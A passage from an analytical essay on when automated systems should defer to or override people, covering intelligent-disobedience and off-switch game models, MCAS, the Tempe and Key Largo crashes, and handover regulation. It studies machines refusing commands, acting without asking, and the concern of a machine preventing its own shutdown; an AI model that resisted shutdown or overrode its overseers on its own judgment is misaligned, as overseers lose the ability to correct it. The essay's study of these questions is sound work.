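3. It infers how the person plans to get there, by crossing at the next corner.
4. It checks the plan against both goals and finds that the crossing is dangerous.
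5. It resolves the conflict by suggesting another route, asking what the person wants or, if necessary, refusing to cross.

The third step lets the robot object early. Turning left may be safe but lead to a crossing the person can't manage, so the robot can suggest another route before the turn. This also adds another way for the robot to be wrong, since the person may never have planned to cross there.

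Mirsky distinguishes kinds of disobedience by how much autonomy they require. A guide dog that stands still at the kerb only refuses to move, while one that pulls its handler around an obstacle briefly takes control. A driverless car with still more autonomy might break the speed limit to get its passenger urgent medical care, but Mirsky thinks current systems aren't capable of the deliberation this would take.

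Most existing examples of machines taking control from people come from navigation. Mirsky explains that a vehicle has a clear goal, defined rules and immediate data from its sensors, whereas surgery has layered goals and feedback that may come late. In one of Mirsky's examples, a surgical robot detects unexpected bleeding and pauses the surgeon's suturing to protect the patient. If the surgeon is suturing to stop that bleeding, the pause does harm.

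Guide dogs are a good model when refusing a command leaves everyone safe. A handler kept waiting on the pavement loses little if the dog is wrong. But an aircraft on a collision course can't wait, and a robot that refuses to release a clamp may be keeping a surgeon from a torn artery.

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the relationship mathematically. A leader proposes an action, and a follower who can recognise harmful actions either obeys or refuses. The follower gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses a point for refusing a harmless one. They show that if a safe route to the goal exists, the best strategies lead to the goal, even though the follower makes the final decision.

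If there is no such route, the players can end up in a "safety trap", in which the leader keeps proposing harmful actions, the follower keeps refusing them, and they never reach the goal. Ten refusals earn the follower ten points, although the leader is no better off than at the start. In an emergency the leader would be worse off, because a patient continues to bleed while the robot refuses. The model omits this deterioration because it assumes that the surroundings do not change. It also assumes that the follower never makes mistakes, though Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems do.

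MCAS shows what such a mistake can do. It was designed to prevent a dangerous nose-up attitude, but it opposed the pilots' correct inputs because its angle-of-attack reading was wrong. Mirsky would let robots disobey only within clearly defined boundaries, with human designers controlling the thresholds. That is sensible, but Boeing's designers did set the thresholds for MCAS, and the problem was their assumptions about sensors and pilots.

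### When an uncertain machine should defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite concern, that a machine might prevent people from switching it off. The paper considers a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide. The robot is meant to benefit the human but does not know whether the action would do so.

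Suppose an action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). A robot that decides alone gets at most max(average of U, 0), which is never larger. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

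This changes if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. R measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, and C is the probability that the human goes against the robot's best estimate. Waiting therefore helps most when the robot is unsure and the human is sensible, and it can do harm when the robot is nearly certain and the human is erratic.

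In a simpler, invented case, a car's computer is 90% sure that there is an obstacle ahead. Braking gains 10 points if the obstacle is real and loses 10 if it isn't, so braking without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. If the driver can veto the braking and judges correctly with probability r, whether or not the obstacle is real, deferring to the driver is worth 0.9 × r × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − r) × 10. The last column repeats the calculation for a needless stop that loses 50 points, perhaps because a lorry is close behind.

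| How often the driver is right | Value of deferring, needless stop costs 10 | Value of deferring, needless stop costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 70% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Braking without asking | 8.0 | 4.0 |

When both kinds of mistake carry a 10-point penalty, deferring to the driver is best only if the driver is right at least 90% of the time, which is also the computer's reliability. When the penalty for a needless stop is 50 points, the driver has to be right only about 64% of the time for the veto to be worthwhile. So a fairly unreliable person can still be a useful check on a machine whose mistakes are dangerous.

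The off-switch game also includes no penalty for consulting the human, but in an emergency consulting takes time. If the delay removes a share d of the benefit of braking, deferring to a perfect driver is worth 9 × (1 − d) points, which is less than 8 once d exceeds 11%. In the earlier example of a car at 30 m/s, the machine could wait 1.25 seconds without losing any of that benefit, but any longer delay ended in a collision.

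The model's description of human error is also too optimistic for emergencies. In the model, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With a typical setting of its error parameter (β = 2), a person wrongly stops an action worth 1 point 38% of the time, but one worth 10 points only 0.7% of the time. The crews over Überlingen and Ethiopia had lives at stake, and the danger made it harder for them to think clearly.

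### What each side can't see

In many emergencies there is little doubt about what the person wants. A driver and a car's software share the goal of avoiding a crash, but they have different information about how to do it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) examine this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a machine should sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

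In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer has the old or new version of an operating system. An assistant knows which version the deletion program was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best choice is to approve only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Asking only about the new program works better because the assistant knows the old one can do little damage, while the new one might crash the computer.

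The same division could suit a surgical robot. It might loosen its grip without permission when it measures too much force on tissue, because the surgeon's approval would add little, but require approval before cutting. The robot would have to detect when loosening its grip would cause harm, such as when it is holding a bleeding vessel.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Nobody had that option over Überlingen, where the controller could not see the TCAS instructions. The BFU later recommended transmitting them to controllers. But in some versions of the game, giving the human more of the information, but not all of it, oddly makes it best for the machine to defer less often.

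### Learning from being overruled

A person's refusal is evidence that the machine may be wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns what someone wants from a series of orders. If the robot has an accurate model of the person, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and better whenever the person makes mistakes. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes.

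The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant factors to the model did less damage and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest having the robot obey the first few orders while checking how often it would have disobeyed if it had followed its model. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot should keep obeying.

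The original MCAS did not use pilots' disagreement as evidence that it might be wrong, even when the Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. Suppose its software had started by assigning a 99% probability to the nose being too high, and that pilots counter a correct nose-down movement 10% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time. Each time the pilots countered it, the odds that the software was right would have fallen to a ninth of their previous value, from 99 to 1 at the start to 11 to 1, then 1.2 to 1, then about 1 to 7, which is a probability of only 12%.

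That calculation gives repeated responses too much weight. It treats each one as new evidence, but a confused crew can repeat the same mistake. The Tupolev's crew kept descending despite two correct TCAS instructions. The 2008 change to TCAS avoids this problem because the computer doesn't have to determine who is right. If one crew keeps descending, the system can direct the other to climb. Even when a machine is right, it may do best to give way if it can't change what the person is doing.

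### When people give way too easily

People can also trust a machine too much, sometimes after very little experience with it. Inagaki describes an experiment on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can brake only gently. Twenty students had to take over when the car in front braked too hard for the system. In the first three trials, they judged for themselves when to take over. In each of the next seven, the car correctly alerted them. In the eleventh, the alert failed, and they responded significantly later.

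Seven correct alerts in one session were enough to make the students rely on the eighth. The experiment does not show how long such reliance lasts, or whether people would follow a plainly wrong instruction from a machine. But it does suggest that people can become less careful about checking a machine because it has worked well.

Failures and unexpected refusals can reduce people's trust in a robot. Mirsky cites research by Robinette and colleagues finding that this trust depends strongly on how consistently the robot seems to perform, especially when time is short. Mirsky infers that a robot may lose a person's trust by disobeying even when it is right. If a robot stops someone from walking into danger, that person may never learn what the danger was and may override the robot next time. Drivers in the simulator were also more willing to accept help with braking than a block on their steering.

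Explanations might help people decide when to give way. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators performed better when they could ask for information as they needed it than when they got it in a fixed order. Asking for information this way could suit a surgical team with several minutes to spare. But a pilot has about five seconds to begin following a TCAS instruction, and a driver may get only a few seconds' warning of a crash, so neither can ask many questions.

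For emergencies this short, Inagaki and colleagues added a step to a standard ten-level scale of automation in 1997. At level 6, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action. At level 7, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. At the new level, 6.5, it announces the action and immediately carries it out. The person can't prevent the action but is less likely to misread it and fight the controls.

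Such a message needs very simple wording. TCAS used to announce "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots needed to climb or descend more slowly, but some sped up instead. Version 7.1 replaced this with "level off, level off", which names the manoeuvre and leaves the pilot less to work out.

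## Who is responsible when a handover fails?

People who want a human to keep final authority often argue that somebody has to answer for the passengers or the patient, and that it would be unfair to hold a person responsible for a machine they can't command. Billings based the pilot's authority on this argument. Clear responsibility also gives victims someone to sue and operators a reason to pay attention.

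Responsibility may be a good reason to give someone authority, but formal authority doesn't prove that they could have prevented an accident. Courts and companies can still conclude that a person must be to blame because they were formally in command. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that US regulations hold pilots legally responsible even while software is flying the aircraft, and that courts have consistently upheld this.

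### The person closest to the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation.

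This is unfair to the operator and makes the next accident more likely, because an investigation that concludes the operator was careless gives engineers little reason to change the design. Designers can also create a crumple zone unintentionally by counting on a response that people can't reliably give, as Boeing did when it assumed pilots would promptly counter MCAS.

Elish's argument is strongest when the operator had no chance to act, and weaker when the operator had plenty of time but spent it looking at a phone. Even then, a machine that rarely fails encourages such inattention.

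*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) offers a way to decide whether a person was really in control. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control, an idea that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must understand what the system can do and that they may have to answer for its actions.

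Neither condition requires anyone to have their hands on the controls. The fighter jet that pulls up while its pilot is unconscious plausibly meets both, because it does what the pilot would want and its engineers understood its limits. A car whose driver is holding the wheel can fail both if it doesn't respond to a pedestrian and the driver has misunderstood what it will do.

The tracing condition is weak because one human is enough to meet it. A company could appoint a supervisor, explain the risks to them and declare the condition met, even if the supervisor never had time to intervene. The theory also provides no way to divide responsibility among several people who meet the condition, which courts often have to do.

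### Tempe: one conviction

Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 after giving its operator 0.2 seconds' warning. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

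The federal investigators had criticised Uber as well as the operator's inattention. They said the company had assessed the risks badly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their complacency.

The case only partly fits Elish's description, because the operator had neglected her job of watching the road. But Uber's design choices also contributed to the crash. A criminal court has to decide whether the defendant is guilty and can't divide responsibility between her and the company. As a result, the only person convicted was the operator, who had the least influence over the design.

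### Key Largo: who was driving?

Civil courts can divide fault, and a Florida jury did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a Level 2 system that he had to supervise. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

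The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the last minute in detail. Control was split between McGee and the car.

| Task | Who was doing it |
|---|---|
| Steering | Autopilot, until it shut off about 1.65 seconds before the crash |
| Speed | McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had taken the car from Autopilot's 45 mph limit to 62 mph |
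| Emergency braking | Disputed, because the two sides disagreed on whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it |
| Watching the road | The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road and the SUV, but sounded no alarm |

About 66 seconds before the crash, the display warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The order reports another visual alert when Autopilot shut off, but one of its footnotes states that he received no alerts after the first.

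Even if the second alert appeared, it came too late for the driver to stop the car. At 62 mph the car covers about 46 metres in 1.65 seconds and needs about 48 metres to stop with hard braking. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have braked for only the last four metres. But if McGee had been looking, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. An attentive driver therefore had a time budget of about nine seconds, far more than in the worked example at the start.

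McGee accepted that it was his job to drive safely and to stop at signs. He also testified that he expected the car to avoid hitting a parked vehicle. In three months, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

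### How the jury divided the blame

Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was solely to blame. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admission that he drove unsafely did not settle the question, partly because of what he had expected Autopilot to do (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

The plaintiffs said that the car should also have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere.

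In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down into $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

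Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that no other car would have stopped when its driver "was telling it to 'go.'" The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that ordinary drivers who are steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take back control, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false activations.

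These are good arguments about the last few seconds, since a car that brakes while the driver is pressing the accelerator may be overruling the driver. But McGee pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way, and Autopilot kept steering. In a different crash, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. That driver had pressed the pedal fully, and federal investigators found that this "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A light press is much weaker evidence of what the driver wants. Six years after the Florida crash, the two sides still disagreed about whether McGee's press had switched off the emergency brake, so McGee could hardly have been sure at the time.

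Tesla's arguments also don't rebut the other two complaints, because a camera or a limit on where Autopilot works would have taken effect long before the emergency. But the plaintiffs had trouble proving that either would have made a difference. Their experts conceded that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Nobody disputed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. A verdict that puts most of the fault on the driver and some on the manufacturer seems reasonable on this evidence, but the exact percentages are a matter of judgement.

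The punitive damages are harder to assess. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, argues that Florida law doesn't allow them when a manufacturer met industry standards, tried to reduce the risks and was not mainly at fault. The last point leaves out that the same design is in every car, so a manufacturer can share the fault for many crashes while a driver causes only one. A manufacturer with a third of the fault in each of 30 similar crashes bears as much total fault as someone wholly to blame for ten. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish is a separate question under Florida law.

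Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the company in July. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. The next table shows what Tesla would owe, in millions of dollars, under the outcomes that it and its supporters have proposed.

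| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| No punitive damages and lower compensation | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The court could also order a new trial. Verdicts like this are rare because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled a case over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the driver. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading. Confidential settlements compensate families but leave other drivers and manufacturers without a public finding on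 who was responsible.

### What the rules require at the moment of transfer

Juries divide blame after a crash. Legislators can settle some of it beforehand, and four sets of rules do this in different ways.

| Rules | What they require when control changes hands | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic | No set notice or time | The driver, unless national law lets an automated system take the driver's place |
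| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A clear demand, enough time to respond, and safe driving in the meantime | A company until the person takes over or the time runs out, then the person |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person must be able to override the system or stop it safely | The provider, who must design the system for human oversight |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must get alerts and be able to stop it remotely | The manufacturer |

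The Vienna Convention of 1968 required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Read strictly, that rules out a car that lets its driver look away. An amendment that took effect in 2016 allows systems that meet UN technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. Another, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an automated system is driving in line with national law. The convention therefore leaves the rules for handovers to each country. The United States never joined it, so it did not apply in Tempe or Key Largo.

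The UK Act gives the most direct answer to Elish's objection. The person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If the car needs the person to take over, it must issue a demand that they can perceive and give them enough time to prepare. It must keep driving safely during this transition period, and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. Their immunity ends when they take control or when the period runs out. The government has said it aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

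The Act can leave drivers unprotected just after they take over. If the transition period is ten seconds, a driver who takes the wheel after three becomes responsible seven seconds earlier than one who waits the full ten, yet people who take over quickly often have little idea of what is around them. A court can consider this when it judges whether the driving was careless, but it would be fairer to protect drivers for a few seconds after they take over. The Act would not have helped McGee, because it covers only cars authorised as self-driving and Autopilot needed constant supervision.

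Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems classed as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Cars and aircraft have their own rules, but an AI-based surgical robot can fall under Article 14 as a medical device. The original start dates were August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

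The article sets no minimum time for a person to intervene. A stop button could satisfy its wording and still be useless to someone who has only a fifth of a second to press it. Regulators could object to such a button under the requirement for effective oversight.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes ordinary cars and aircraft but would cover many mobile robots, such as one that delivers supplies around a hospital. A human supervisor must be able to stop such a machine remotely or send it to a safe position, and the machine must alert them when they need to intervene. These measures suit a robot that can wait in a corridor but are less useful when it is about to run into a patient, so it also needs protection that works without the supervisor.

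### When the surgeon could not step in

Suppose a surgical robot cuts the wrong duct during a movement that lasts a tenth of a second. The supervising surgeon is watching, but nobody could press the stop button in time.

*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) argues that responsibility becomes less clear as robots grow more autonomous, because the surgeon, the support staff and the robot share the work and the oversight. Harm can also come from interactions between parts managed by different organisations, even when each organisation has done its job competently.

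In this example it would make little sense to blame the surgeon for a slow reaction. The surgeon could still be negligent for choosing the robot for an unsuitable patient, ignoring an earlier error or approving a plan that was visibly wrong. The hospital would be responsible for poor training or maintenance, and for having nobody in the room who could finish the operation by hand. A cut too quick for any supervisor to stop suggests a design fault, because the manufacturer chose how fast the instrument could move near delicate tissue.

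A consent button can obscure who is responsible. If the robot asks for approval before each cut, the surgeon will have approved any cut that goes wrong and will look responsible for it. But if the surgeon can't tell from the screen whether the robot has aligned its scan correctly, they have no good basis for approving or refusing. The button then mostly shifts blame from the manufacturer to the surgeon.

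Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms in international trade that set out which risks the buyer and seller each bear. A hospital and a manufacturer could agree before an operation who is responsible for each function, much as a resuscitation team assigns roles. This would simplify disputes between them, but it should not decide what an injured patient can claim, because the patient had no part in the agreement. The researchers also want a standard way to report accidents, so that regulators can learn from them.

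### What an investigator needs to know

To divide blame fairly, investigators need to know who had control, when it changed and what each party was told. The Key Largo crash shows that "Autopilot was engaged" is too vague. Investigators need separate records for steering, speed and braking, because different parties may have been handling each. The records should also include what the sensors detected, what the person did with the pedals and wheel, and every alert, noting whether it was a sound or only a symbol that someone looking at the floor would miss.

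Logs need precise time stamps. A car at 62 mph travels almost 28 metres in a second, and a log in whole seconds can't always show whether the driver braked before or after an alert. UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to record when the system switches on or off, when it issues a takeover request and when the driver overrides it, but only to the nearest second. That is precise enough for a ten-second takeover request, but not for a handover at the last second.

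Establishing responsibility also requires access to the data. The Tesla's computer compiled its crash data into a "snapshot", stored it in the car and prepared it for transmission to the company, according to an April ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). When the plaintiffs asked for the snapshot, Tesla said it could not find it. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told The Spokesman-Review that the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had done nothing improper. Tesla noted in its motion that Judge Bloom had rejected the claim that it acted in bad faith.

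Even an honest mistake of this kind leaves a driver or a bereaved family depending on the company they are suing. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened. That is sensible, but an injured pedestrian can't instruct the driver's insurer. It would be safer to require the car to keep a protected copy of its data that investigators can read without the manufacturer's help.
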